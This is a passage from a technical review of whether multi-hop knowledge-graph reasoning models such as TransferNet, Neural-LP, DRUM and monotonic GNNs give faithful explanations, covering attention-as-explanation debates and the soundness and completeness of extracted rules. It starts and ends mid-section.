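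So for roughly a third of the questions, whether the answer is right depends on the mask, which is not one of the hops. The mask's share of the reasoning depends on how many wrong entities the hops leave for it to remove, which the paper doesn't report. If the hops leave only a year and a genre, the path still explains most of the answer, but if they leave everything that the text connects to a film, the mask is close to a shortcut. An intervention that combines the entity scores from a question about where a book appeared with the mask from a question about when it appeared could help distinguish these cases.

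### Perfect answers and two pictures

Shi and colleagues' evidence for interpretability is a figure with two three-hop questions. In the first, the model goes from a film to its director through "directed by", to the director's other films through the same relation in reverse, and to their casts through "starred actors". The second question uses the text version and asks about a film's screenwriter. At the first hop, the model activates the sentence "based on the novel of the same name by", which leads to the novelist Harold Bell Wright. At the last hop, it activates both "Western" and "1926", and the mask, which the figure labels, removes "Western".

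The first step of the second example is debatable because a novelist is not necessarily the screenwriter. MetaQA's "written by" relation may well cover both, in which case the step would match the gold path but still be wrong about the film. The figure doesn't show how often this happens, and the paper has no table of step accuracy.

Checking TransferNet's intermediate steps on MetaQA would have been easy. *Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering with Hyperbolic Representations* (2025) reports that MetaQA supplies the intermediate relations for each question, and uses them to rebuild the whole chain. There are also few distinct chains to check, because the questions are generated from templates. *ReasoningLM* (2024) drew one training question per template and got 161 one-hop, 210 two-hop and 150 three-hop questions. TransferNet takes its relations from the question alone, so it should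 follow much the same relations for questions from the same template, whichever film or person they name. By inspecting about 150 relation sequences, a researcher could get a good idea of the steps behind all 14,274 three-hop test questions.

TransferNet's answers indirectly suggest that its relations on the label version of MetaQA are right nearly all the time. The model can reach an answer only through these relations, and each three-hop template has about 95 test questions. A wrong relation sequence would have to produce a correct top answer for every one of them. That can happen when a question asks for a genre and most paths end at "drama", but it is unlikely to be common. The argument doesn't apply to the text version, where the mask also has an influence, or to WebQSP, where more than a quarter of the answers are wrong.

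(Perfect accuracy has a narrower meaning than it seems, too. The measure, Hits@1, only requires the single highest-scoring entity to be a correct answer. The one-hop score is lower, at 97.5%, partly through no fault of the model. Asked who acted in *The Last of the Mohicans*, it gives the casts of both films of that name in the graph, and the dataset accepts only the 1920 one.)

### Whether attention explains a prediction

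Shi and colleagues call TransferNet "fully attention-based" and infer that people can easily visualise and understand its steps. Two years earlier, Jain and Wallace (2019) had challenged that inference in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied networks that read a text in both directions and then average the resulting word vectors with attention weights. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

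For the first test, they compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and with the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Most average correlations with gradients were between 0.2 and 0.5. On a synthetic task that requires chaining two facts from a story, the correlation was 0.17, but the network got 48% of those questions right, so it may not have learned to chain the facts at all. When they replaced the two-directional reader with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on the same task rose to 0.84.

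For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The output often barely changed. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but the prediction was essentially the same. The exceptions included cases where a network detected diabetes in a patient's record. Changing the weights there did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

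Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without requiring that any trained network would produce them. With 179 words in an average review and a single number as the output, many weightings inevitably give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

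Their first experiment fixed all attention weights to be equal. This hardly affected accuracy on two news datasets, so those datasets could not provide evidence about attention either way. They next trained complete adversarial networks to imitate the original predictions on every text while using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights could not move as far as in the earlier search without affecting the predictions.

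They tested whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones by giving each set to a simpler network that processes words one at a time. The table shows the network's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
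| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, and in three of the four tasks the adversarial weights were much worse. Attention therefore picks out words that are informative about the label, but this does not show that the original network relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that their adversarial results are a reason for caution when seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

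Later work has not ended the dispute. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) limited their human studies to tasks where attention correlates with other importance measures, and still concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. But they measured people's trust and reliance, not faithfulness. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicts that the dispute will not be settled soon.

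The criticism applies to the question words that TransferNet highlights, but not to the rest of its display. The weights on those words are the kind of attention that Jain and Wallace examined. The network processes the question in both directions before it applies attention, so the vector for "wife" can contain information about any other word, and a high weight on "wife" doesn't show that "wife" was responsible. Entity scores don't mix in this way. Bea's score multiplies only the edges that leave Bea, and swapping the scores of Bea and Dan would start the next hop from the wrong person. In this respect they resemble the simple encoder, for which attention agreed much better with the other measures. The case for TransferNet's transparency depends on how it uses its entity and relation scores, whether or not they are called attention.

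### Training signals from both ends of the path

He, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering by Learning Intermediate Supervision Signals*, measured step accuracy on MetaQA for a different model, which they adapted from the Neural State Machine in *Learning by Abstraction*. Like TransferNet, their model produces a probability for every entity at each step, and these probabilities determine how much each entity contributes to its neighbours at the next step. But the model computes the probabilities from entity vectors, which start as summaries of the relations around each entity and carry information from step to step. An entity can therefore score highly for reasons other than its neighbours' scores at the previous step, so the displayed probabilities are not the only way information reaches the answer.

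He and colleagues aimed to prevent spurious paths, which reach a correct answer through the wrong relations. For example, one MetaQA question is about the genres of films that star the actors in *The Nine Lives of Fritz the Cat*, but a path through directors instead of actors can also reach a correct genre.

Their solution uses two networks, a teacher and a student. During training the answer is known, so the teacher can reason forwards from the entity in the question and backwards from the answer. On a path of $n$ hops, the entities after $k$ forward steps should be the same as those after $n-k$ backward steps. The teacher's loss penalises any difference between the two distributions:

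$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D_{JS}\left(p_f^{(k)},\, p_b^{(n-k)}\right)$$

Here $p_f$ and $p_b$ are the forward and backward distributions, and $D_{JS}$ measures the distance between them, which is 0 when they are identical. The student is then trained to match the average of the two distributions at each intermediate step and the correct answer at the end. In the example, the director Robert Taylor leads forwards to films such as *Devil's Doorway*, which a backward search from the answer doesn't reach, and this mismatch counts against including him.

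The method can't remove every spurious path. In Ana's graph, a backward search from the hospital reaches both Bea and Carl, and both lead back to Ana. If the teacher selected Carl in both directions, there would be no mismatch to correct.

MetaQA's questions come from templates, so He and colleagues could recover the correct entities at the intermediate hops. They compared these with the entities each network found on three-hop questions. Precision is the share of a network's entities that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct entities that the network found. All figures are percentages.

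| | Hop 1 precision | Hop 1 recall | Hop 2 precision | Hop 2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 61.0 | 60.6 | 99.9 | 70.2 |
| Teacher, separate networks | 80.0 | 59.0 | 95.0 | 68.9 |
| Teacher, linked networks | 99.9 | 56.0 | 99.7 | 63.0 |

In the "linked" teacher, forward and backward reasoning share the instructions derived from the question, and backward reasoning starts from forward reasoning's final state.

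The student without a teacher gives a correct top answer to 98.9% of these questions, but about 40% of the entities it finds at the first hop are wrong. A reader who trusted the first step it displays would often be misled, even when the answer is correct. This is the clearest evidence in this group of models that answer accuracy is a poor guide to step accuracy.

However, the second hop's precision is 99.9%, even though the first hop makes so many errors. The wrong entities may have no effect because the second relation doesn't lead anywhere from them. For example, if the first hop includes a director who never acted, and the second follows the relation from actors to their films, the director contributes nothing. Alternatively, the entity vectors may supply information that the first-hop probabilities lack, in which case the model partly bypasses the first step. Setting the wrong entities'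 probabilities to zero would not distinguish these explanations, because the answer should stay the same under both. A better test would be to move all the probability to a wrong entity that does have edges for the second relation.

Sometimes a high score for the wrong entity affects the answer. For a question about films by the screenwriter of *The Music Lovers*, the student gave 0.51 to the screenwriter, Melvyn Bragg, and 0.48 to the director, Ken Russell. It then answered "Drama" instead of "War". Showing only the top entity would have made the first step look correct. The teacher gave Bragg 0.99, and the student that learned from it answered correctly. He et al. don't include the taught student in their comparison of steps, so this one case is the main evidence that its steps improved.

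The linked teacher did improve the student's answers on WebQSP, raising accuracy from 68.7% to 74.3%. Most of that gain doesn't depend on agreement between the two directions, since a teacher without the agreement term still brought the student to 73.0%. On the harder ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), the gain was small, from 47.6% to 48.8%, and disappeared without the agreement term. On MetaQA, the teacher made no difference with full training data, where there was little room to improve, but with one training question per template it raised three-hop accuracy from 90.6% to 95.6%. A follow-up, *Knowledge-enhanced Iterative Instruction Generation and Reasoning for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2022), criticises the method for keeping its instructions fixed throughout reasoning, which makes it harder to revise a wrong intermediate entity.

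### Later measurements

More recent systems often have a language model propose relation paths, and some studies now report the accuracy of both the paths and the answers. *Reward on Path* compares several of these systems on WebQSP, whose annotated database queries provide a reference path. One system, RPO-RAG, gave a correct top answer to 80.7% of questions but ranked the reference path first for only 46.6%. The paper's own system answered 86.0% correctly and ranked the reference path first for 83.1%. These systems pass several paths to a language model that writes the answer, and RPO-RAG's list contained the reference path for 82.8% of questions. Its top path is therefore a poor explanation, although the list usually contains a better one.

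The same study tested how well a question's answers identify its reference path. For training questions with several paths to an answer, it ranked the paths by how closely their endpoints matched the full set of correct answers. The reference path came first for 71.3% of questions on WebQSP but only 22.2% on CWQ. A model trained to score paths on many questions at once, still using only their answers, ranked the reference path first for 90.2% on WebQSP and 71.8% on CWQ. A path that reaches the right answer by chance for one question will often fail on another with similar wording. This supports a favourable view of TransferNet's steps on MetaQA, where about 114,000 three-hop training questions share some 150 templates.

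*AdaPath* (2026) measures accuracy at each depth on biomedical graphs and finds that the accuracy of baseline path-finding methods drops sharply after the entity named in the question. Two of its datasets have no released gold paths, so for those it can check only whether a proposed path can be followed in the graph. A wrong path can pass that check.

Step accuracy is harder to find for models that compute a relation distribution for each token. Gupta and Lewis (2018), in *Neural Compositional Denotational Semantics for Question Answering*, give every question word its own distribution and use it to form a weighted graph for that word:

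$$p(r\mid w) \propto \exp(v_r\cdot v_w), \qquad A^w = \sum_r p(r\mid w)\,A_r$$

The vectors $v_r$ and $v_w$ represent the relation and the word, and $A_r$ records which entities relation $r$ connects. In a question about coloured shapes, "left" would ideally select the edges labelled "left". The word vector doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so the distribution for "left" reflects only that word, which avoids the problem with TransferNet's highlighted words. The model then combines words into phrases, and each phrase can have its own set of entities. This set is a partial aggregation that people can read.

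Gupta and Lewis's model, trained only on answers, answered 99.9% of short questions and 84.6% of longer ones correctly. They attribute most of the errors to the way it grouped words. In "Are four red spheres beneath a metallic thing small?", it grouped "metallic thing small" together. The answer could be wrong even if every word in that phrase had the right meaning, so per-word accuracy would miss the main fault. The model also averages over all possible groupings, so a display of the most probable one omits the others. Gupta and Lewis evaluate the answers and call the groupings linguistically plausible, but they don't score the relation distributions.

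Hu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering Language Models with Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Question Answering*, insert a special token after each entity in the question. At each step, the language model computes a relation distribution from that token, moves probability through Wikidata, and adds an average of the entities it reaches to its internal state. Later layers may or may not use this information. With two steps of reasoning, the graph raised accuracy on CWQ from 16.7% to 27.1% for the larger of two language models. But that model could already answer some of the questions without a graph, and for those a displayed path may not have influenced the answer.

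The paper tests the paths by deleting all the edges for one relation at a time. Accuracy fell sharply for a one-step version of the model but much less for a two-step version. The paper explains the difference by indirect rules inferred from the average relation scores. To find a country's capital, for example, the model can look up where its president lives or where its central bank is. These rules are sensible, but an average over many questions may not describe the path behind any one answer. Deleting the president and central-bank edges along with the capital edges would be a more direct test, because accuracy on capitals should then fall if the model relies on those rules.

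## Neural-LP and DRUM: rules read off the step weights

Hu, Xu and colleagues inferred their rules about capitals from average relation scores. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural-LP, a model whose weights can be multiplied together to give rules directly. Its main task is to predict facts missing from a knowledge graph. A query consists of a relation and an entity, such as "uncle" and Ana, and the model ranks the entities in the graph as possible answers.

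Neural-LP moves scores along edges much as TransferNet does, but it computes its weights from the relation alone, so it uses the same weights to find Ana's uncle as to find anyone else's. One set of rules can therefore describe how the model finds uncles in any graph. Yang and colleagues call such rules interpretable and expect them to "provide insight to inference results".

### Multiplying out the weights

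Suppose the model looks for uncles in two steps, with these weights:

| | parent | aunt | brother | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Let $M_k$ be a matrix with a 1 wherever relation $k$ leads from one entity to another, and let the row vector $v$ have a 1 for Ana and 0 for everyone else. The scores are then

$$v\,(0.6M_{\text{parent}}+0.4M_{\text{aunt}})(0.7M_{\text{brother}}+0.3M_{\text{husband}})$$

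Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and each term corresponds to a rule:

- parent, then brother: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- aunt, then brother: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- parent, then husband: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- aunt, then husband: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

The first term becomes the rule that if Z is X's parent and Y is Z's brother, then Y is X's uncle. Yang and colleagues call the product of the weights the rule's confidence.

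The full model also has to allow for rules of different lengths. It stores the entity scores from every step, and each new step starts from a weighted average of everything stored so far:

$$u_0=v,\qquad u_t=\Big(\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} b_t^\tau u_\tau\Big)\sum_k a_t^k M_k,\qquad u_{T+1}=\sum_{\tau=0}^{T} b_{T+1}^\tau u_\tau$$

Here $a_t^k$ is the weight of relation $k$ at step $t$, $b_t^\tau$ is the weight that step $t$ gives to the scores from step $\tau$, and $u_{T+1}$ holds the final scores. The extraction procedure recovers the rules by keeping a list of partial rules. At each step it extends each partial rule with every relation and multiplies the rule's confidence by the weights involved.

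When Yang and colleagues list learned rules, they divide each confidence by the largest one for that relation, so the top rule always shows 1.00, even if its actual weight is tiny. For the place where someone married, the top rule picks any place inside the person's country of nationality. The rule that picks the country itself gets 0.35, and the rule that picks places inside somewhere the person has lived gets 0.24. A confidence of 1.00 doesn't mean that a rule is always true, since the top rule here would predict that a person married in every town in their country.

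The model probably does rely on paths. It stores no entity vectors, so it can't memorise facts about particular entities. Yang and colleagues tested it on entities absent from its training data, using a difficult subset of Freebase. The correct answer was among its top ten for 28.0% of queries, compared with 36.2% in the ordinary test. TransE, which learns a vector for each entity, scored 0.5% on the unseen entities.

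### Wrong rules that the model does use

In the uncle example, two of the four rules are sensible: a parent's brother and an aunt's husband. The other two are weaker, because a parent's husband is a father or stepfather, and an aunt's brother may be Ana's own father. Yet both weaker rules have higher confidence than the rule for an aunt's husband.

Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, showed that this kind of error is unavoidable when a model has only one set of weights per step. The two bad rules have confidences of 0.28 and 0.18, and the two good ones have 0.42 and 0.12. Each pair multiplies to 0.0504 because both products contain the same four weights, so the bad rules can't both score lower than the weaker good rule. If two good three-step rules share no relations, at least two other rules must have at least as much confidence as the weaker good rule. The result applies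 to Neural-LP for rules of the maximum length.

DRUM, the model that Sadeghian and colleagues propose, adds up the results of several sub-models, each with its own weights:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\sum_k a_{j,i,k}M_k$$

One sub-model can now follow "parent" and "brother" while another follows "aunt" and "husband", without producing rules that mix the two pairs. To handle shorter rules, DRUM adds a relation that leads from each entity to itself. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that, with enough sub-models, DRUM can represent any list of rules with any confidences, without adding other rules, although training may not find the weights that do this.

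On a dataset of family relationships, one of Neural-LP's top three rules for "son" was that a person's brother is their son. Two students read the ranked rules and stopped at the first error. For "sister", they accepted three of Neural-LP's rules and ten of DRUM's.

But a false rule about brothers and sons reflects an error in the model, not in the extraction, because the model does give weight to that path. The display that shows Carl is likewise an accurate record of an error. Readers can find false rules in the list, but they can't tell from it whether the rules account for the model's predictions.

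### Soundness and completeness

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, asked this second question mathematically. Let $M(D)$ be the facts a model predicts from a graph $D$, and let $R(D)$ be the facts a set of rules derives when applied once to $D$.

On a graph $D$, the rules derive a set of facts $R(D)$ and the model predicts a set $M(D)$. The rules are sound if they derive only facts that the model predicts, $R(D)\subseteq M(D)$, and complete if they derive every fact that it predicts, $M(D)\subseteq R(D)$, where each condition must hold for every graph $D$.

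Tena Cucala and colleagues call rules faithful if they are both sound and complete. This is stricter than the ordinary sense of faithfulness, because a single mismatch on any possible graph makes the rules unfaithful. The definitions compare only predictions, but each rule extracted from Neural-LP comes from a term in the model's arithmetic, so it is also connected to how the model computes its predictions.

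*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) illustrates soundness and completeness with a model that suggests diagnoses. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu. The rule that a patient has any disease indicated by a symptom is unsound, because it implies that Alice also has tuberculosis, which the model doesn't predict. An incomplete set of rules might contain nothing that explains the flu diagnosis.

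These definitions require a yes-or-no prediction, so Tena Cucala and colleagues count a fact as predicted when its score exceeds a threshold $\beta$. They extract the rules whose confidence exceeds a second threshold, $\gamma$, and prove that these rules are sound whenever $\gamma\geq\beta$. Because no weight is negative, no path can lower a score, so a single path that fits a rule with confidence above $\beta$ is enough to raise the score above $\beta$.

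Soundness can fail with a lower extraction threshold. Suppose a model has a prediction threshold of 0.5 and only one rule, with a confidence of 0.5. A single matching path gives a score of exactly 0.5, which isn't above the prediction threshold, so the model doesn't predict the fact. With any extraction threshold $\gamma$ below 0.5, the procedure would still extract the rule, and the rule would derive the fact.

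### One path fails and two succeed

Completeness is a harder problem, and no choice of threshold solves it. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that for some Neural-LP models, no set of ordinary if-then rules is faithful. (Ordinary rules here are those of Datalog, a standard language for rules over facts.)

Their proof uses a model whose only rule follows the same relation twice. The two steps have weights of 0.5 and 1, so each matching path contributes 0.5 to the score. In the first graph, the relation leads from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $d$. This single path from $a$ to $d$ gives a score of 0.5, which is below the prediction threshold of 0.75, so the model predicts nothing. The second graph adds another path from $a$ to $d$, through $c$. This raises the score to 1, and the model predicts a link between $a$ and $d$.

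Any complete set of rules must derive that link in the second graph. An ordinary rule can't require two entities to be different, so a rule that requires a path through $z_1$ and another through $z_2$ also applies when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both $b$. The rules must therefore derive the same link from the first graph, where $b$ can be used for both variables. (This assumes that the rules don't mention $c$ by name, which is safe because a finite set of rules always leaves some name unused.) But the model predicts nothing from the first graph, so the rules are unsound.

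Wang and colleagues prove the same results for DRUM. In their medical example, each path leads from Alice to someone she has been in contact with, and from that person to a diagnosis of flu. Each path adds 1 to the score, and the threshold is 1.5, so the model predicts flu only if Alice has been in contact with at least two flu patients.

The extraction procedure can't represent this. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, the only rule has a confidence of 1, so the procedure returns no rules and leaves the flu prediction unexplained. With $\gamma$ below 1, it returns the rule that contact with one flu patient means flu, which misrepresents the model. A doctor who relied on that rule would expect a flu diagnosis for every patient with one infected contact.

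### Why the scores count paths

Yang and colleagues describe the score of an answer as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply it. That would count each rule once, however many paths fit it. But matrix multiplication adds up every path, which is how eight weak paths could make Olaf the answer in TransferNet. If $A$ and $B$ are the matrices for two relations, each entry of $AB$ is

$$(AB)_{ij}=\sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$$

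which is the number of two-step paths from $i$ to $j$, as Sadeghian and colleagues point out. For DRUM, Wang and colleagues write the score of a possible answer $y$ for an entity $x$ as

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\sum_r w_r\,n_r(x,y)$$

where $w_r$ is the total weight of rule $r$ and $n_r(x,y)$ is the number of ways in which the rule connects $x$ to $y$.

This formula is a faithful account of how the weights produce a score, but it is too long to be much use to a reader. With 237 relations, there are 56,169 two-step rules, and more if the model can follow relations backwards. The account stops being faithful when the procedure keeps only the larger weights and turns each one into an if-then rule, because an if-then rule cannot include $n_r$.

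Besides the problem with counting, extracted rules miss predictions that depend on a combination of rules. Two different rules, each with a confidence of 0.4, can together raise a score above 0.75. An ordinary rule could express this by requiring both paths. Wang and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is diagnosed with flu because she has a fever and has been in contact with a flu patient. The original procedures miss such combinations because they only output rules with a single chain.

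The same rule can also get weight in several ways. In a three-step Neural-LP model, a one-relation rule can use the first, second or third step, and the extraction procedure treats these as three separate rules. If each has a confidence of 0.3, a single edge in the graph gets a score of 0.9, but none of the three rules passes an extraction threshold of 0.75. DRUM's procedure has a similar gap, because it takes the largest of the alternatives, whereas the model adds them.

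### How many predictions the rules cover

To find out whether these failures are rare in practice, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained three-step Neural-LP models on twelve benchmarks, four each from FB15K-237 (a subset of Freebase), NELL-995 (facts that software gathered from the web) and WN18RR (relations between English words). They extracted rules with $\gamma=\beta$, the lowest setting that guarantees soundness, and compared how many facts the rules derived with how many the model predicted.

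On FB15K-237 and NELL-995, the rules often derived less than 3% of the predicted facts. On WN18RR, they typically derived between 5% and 30%. Lower confidence thresholds improved coverage. In a three-step model, a three-relation rule's confidence is the product of seven weights, most of them below 0.5. Since $0.5^7$ is about 0.008, the number of extracted rules drops quickly once the threshold reaches 0.01.

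The weights at each step add up to 1, so the confidences of all the rules for one relation also add up to 1. This limits how many rules can pass a confidence cutoff. At most one can exceed 0.5, and fewer than ten can exceed 0.1.

Wang and colleagues found similar results for DRUM. They tested two-step models with three sub-models on the same twelve benchmarks, at thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1. The rules never covered more than 6.25% of the predicted facts, and in several cases they covered none.

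These figures are strong evidence that the extracted rules don't explain all of the models' predictions. They don't show how much of the gap is due to counting, because rules that add up and rules whose weight is split among several steps also contribute to it. They also don't separate correct predictions from mistakes, so the rules might cover a larger or smaller share of the correct ones.

The rules can also mislead readers when Neural-LP ranks answers, which is what Yang and colleagues designed it to do and which requires no threshold. Suppose one candidate is connected to Ana by a single path with a confidence of 0.5, and another by two paths with a confidence of 0.4 each. The second candidate wins by 0.8 to 0.5, but someone reading the list of rules would expect the first to win.

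### Replacing sums with maxima

If counting causes the problem, one solution is to build a model that can't count. Tena Cucala and colleagues propose max-Neural-LP, which replaces every sum in the calculation with a maximum. The matrix product, for instance, becomes

$$(A\otimes B)_{ij}=\max_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$$

In the proof example, adding the second path now leaves the score at max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, so the model predicts nothing in either graph. In general, an answer's score is now the highest confidence of any single path to it, so confidences from different rules, or from several versions of the same rule, can't add up. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that the original extraction procedure gives a faithful set of rules for every such model, as long as $\gamma=\beta$.

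This is a rare case where an explanation matches a neural model on every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg call such an explanation a "unicorn", and it is possible here because the designers changed the model to suit the explanation. The explanation of a single prediction can also be very short, since one rule and one path account for the whole score.

Max-Neural-LP performed about as well as Neural-LP on the twelve benchmarks, but the complete set of rules may be very long. The best prediction threshold was typically around 0.00001, and tens of thousands of rules for a single relation could have confidences above that. A set that large can be faithful without giving a reader any overall picture of the model.

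### Rules that count

Wang and colleagues instead leave DRUM unchanged and make the rules more expressive by letting them require entities to be different. Such a rule can describe the flu model exactly: Alice has flu if she has been in contact with $z_1$ and $z_2$, both have flu, and $z_1\neq z_2$.

There is no limit to the number of contacts that Alice could have, but the rules don't need to count all of them. Once there are enough matching paths to pass the threshold, further paths make no difference. For a rule with weight $w$, that number is

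$$\left\lfloor \beta/w\right\rfloor+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Both the flu example (1.5 and 1) and the earlier proof (0.75 and 0.5) give 2. A finite set of counting rules is therefore enough, and Wang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a faithful one for any DRUM model.

The algorithm is far too slow to use on real models because it checks every combination of counts across all possible chains. The smallest WN18RR benchmark has nine relations. Since DRUM can follow each one in either direction, there are 18 + 18² = 342 chains of one or two steps. Even if the algorithm only checked whether each chain was present, there would be $2^{342}$ combinations, or more than $10^{100}$.

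A practical alternative is to extract rules for one graph. For each fact that the model predicts, the algorithm finds every path between its two entities, counts how many follow each sequence of relations, and writes a rule that requires those counts. These rules are sound for every graph but guaranteed to be complete only for the graph they came from. Extraction took less than three minutes on every benchmark. One of the slowest was the first NELL-995 benchmark, where a few highly connected entities produced up to 1.5 million paths of three steps or fewer.

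This method explains why the model predicted a particular fact, which is what a user is most likely to ask. But it loses the main attraction of rules, that a short list might describe the model's behaviour in general. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the rules can be hard to interpret because they contain so many conditions.

### What the restrictions cost

Wang and colleagues also built two restricted versions of DRUM. One, SMDRUM, takes maxima inside each sub-model but still sums the sub-models' outputs. It can't count arbitrarily many paths, but it can combine different kinds of evidence, such as a fever and contact with a flu patient. Ordinary rules can describe it exactly, although extracting them takes exponential time, and on one FB15K-237 benchmark the extraction hadn't finished after three hours.

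MMDRUM uses maxima throughout, so each prediction depends on a single path. The algorithm extracts a faithful set of rules in seconds, but the model can no longer learn that someone is probably a citizen of a country if they were born there and also live there. The table shows F1 scores as percentages for five of the thirteen datasets in the study.

| Dataset | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
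| FB15K-237 v1 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995 v2 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| WN18RR v2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

The restrictions make almost no difference on FB15K-237 or on most of the NELL-995 benchmarks, and on Family the most restricted model is the best of the three. On WN18RR, performance falls steadily as the restrictions increase. The drop from 85.4 to 31.9 on NELL-995 v1 is exceptional. Only four points of it come from the change from DRUM to SMDRUM, and most of it comes from no longer adding the sub-models together.

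Even that overstates how much the model lost. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 100 true and 100 false facts, where DRUM found 76 of the true facts and MMDRUM found 19. MMDRUM accepted none of the false ones, which suggests its threshold was too strict. The area under the precision-recall curve, which takes all thresholds into account, fell much less, from 84.4 to 66.9.

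A rule can be faithful to the model and still be false about the world. One of MMDRUM's ten highest-scoring rules on Family is that X is Y's sister if X is the daughter of Z and Z is the mother of Y. The rule doesn't require X and Y to be different people, so it implies that every woman with a mother is her own sister. Because the rule is provably faithful, the model makes the same mistake.

### Extensions to graph neural networks

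Newer models outperform Neural-LP at completing knowledge graphs. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) includes Neural-LP as a baseline, and it scores well below NBFNet, a graph neural network. Such networks represent each entity as a vector and update it in layers. Each layer computes an entity's new vector from its old one and a combination of its neighbours' vectors, usually their maximum, sum or mean. After two layers, the vector can contain information from two hops away, but unlike Neural-LP, the network has no list of relation weights to multiply out.

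Researchers can still extract rules from some of these networks, and the type of rule depends on how the network combines neighbours. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) summarises earlier results for networks whose weights are never negative. Ordinary rules can describe such a network exactly if it takes maxima, but if it takes sums, the rules also need to require that entities differ, as they do for DRUM.

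Those earlier results covered networks that could predict links only between entities that were already linked in some way. Morris and colleagues extend them to the more common design, in which a scoring function uses any two entities' vectors to decide whether a relation holds between them. They require that the score never fall when the numbers in either vector rise. Many scoring functions can meet this condition if their weights aren't negative, but TransE can't because it subtracts one entity's vector from the other's.

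With this restriction, adding facts to a graph can never remove a prediction, so we can test a rule on a tiny graph. For the rule about a parent's brother, we run the model on a graph that contains only a person, a parent and the parent's brother. If the model predicts "uncle" there, it will also predict it in any larger graph that contains the same pattern. The full test repeats this for every way two of the rule's variables could refer to the same entity. In the experiments, restricting the models either reduced performance slightly or improved it, and many rules passed the test.

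Networks that take the mean are much harder to describe with rules. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, show that such a network can learn to predict a property when at least half of an entity's neighbours have it. No formula of first-order logic can express "at least half" for graphs of every size, so even rules with counting conditions cannot fully describe such a network.

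Averaging over neighbours also makes most simple rules unsound. If a network predicts flu for a person whose only contact has flu, adding 99 healthy contacts lowers the average to 0.01, and the prediction may disappear. The rule that anyone with an infected contact has flu can be sound only if the network predicts flu for anyone with any contact, healthy or not. Morris and Horrocks prove a general version of this for a broad class of rules that only require certain facts to be present. Whenever such a rule is sound, it is already covered by simpler sound rules that use only the entity's own properties and whether it has neighbours of a given type, so a two-hop rule of this class never adds anything.

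They can still explain individual predictions by describing an entity's whole neighbourhood and limiting how many neighbours it may have. On an artificial dataset about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Checking first for a simpler sound rule reduced the average to 11.

Test results were a poor guide to whether a network had learned sensible rules. On a dataset that other researchers had filled out using simple symmetry rules, the restricted network scored perfectly, but Morris and Horrocks found almost no sound rules of the simple kind. On the university data, the network had an F1 of 91.9, but one of its sound rules was that everything is a publication. Publications in that dataset have no incoming edges, so the network had learned to recognise them without evidence from neighbours. On FB15K-237, an average of 29 sound rules had no conditions, so the network would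 predict the relations in those rules for every pair of entities it considered.

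## Path-finding agents: right answers by unreasonable paths

Neural-LP and DRUM can add up thousands of paths to score one answer, so a short list of rules rarely accounts for the result. A path-finding agent seems to avoid this problem because it follows a single path and answers with the entity at the end. *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such agent, MINERVA, which answers the same kind of query as Neural-LP. To find who shared a Nobel Peace Prize with Malala Yousafzai, for example, it can move from her to the 2014 prize and then to Kailash Satyarthi. Das and colleagues present the path as an "interpretable provenance" for the answer.

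### Choosing edges and earning rewards

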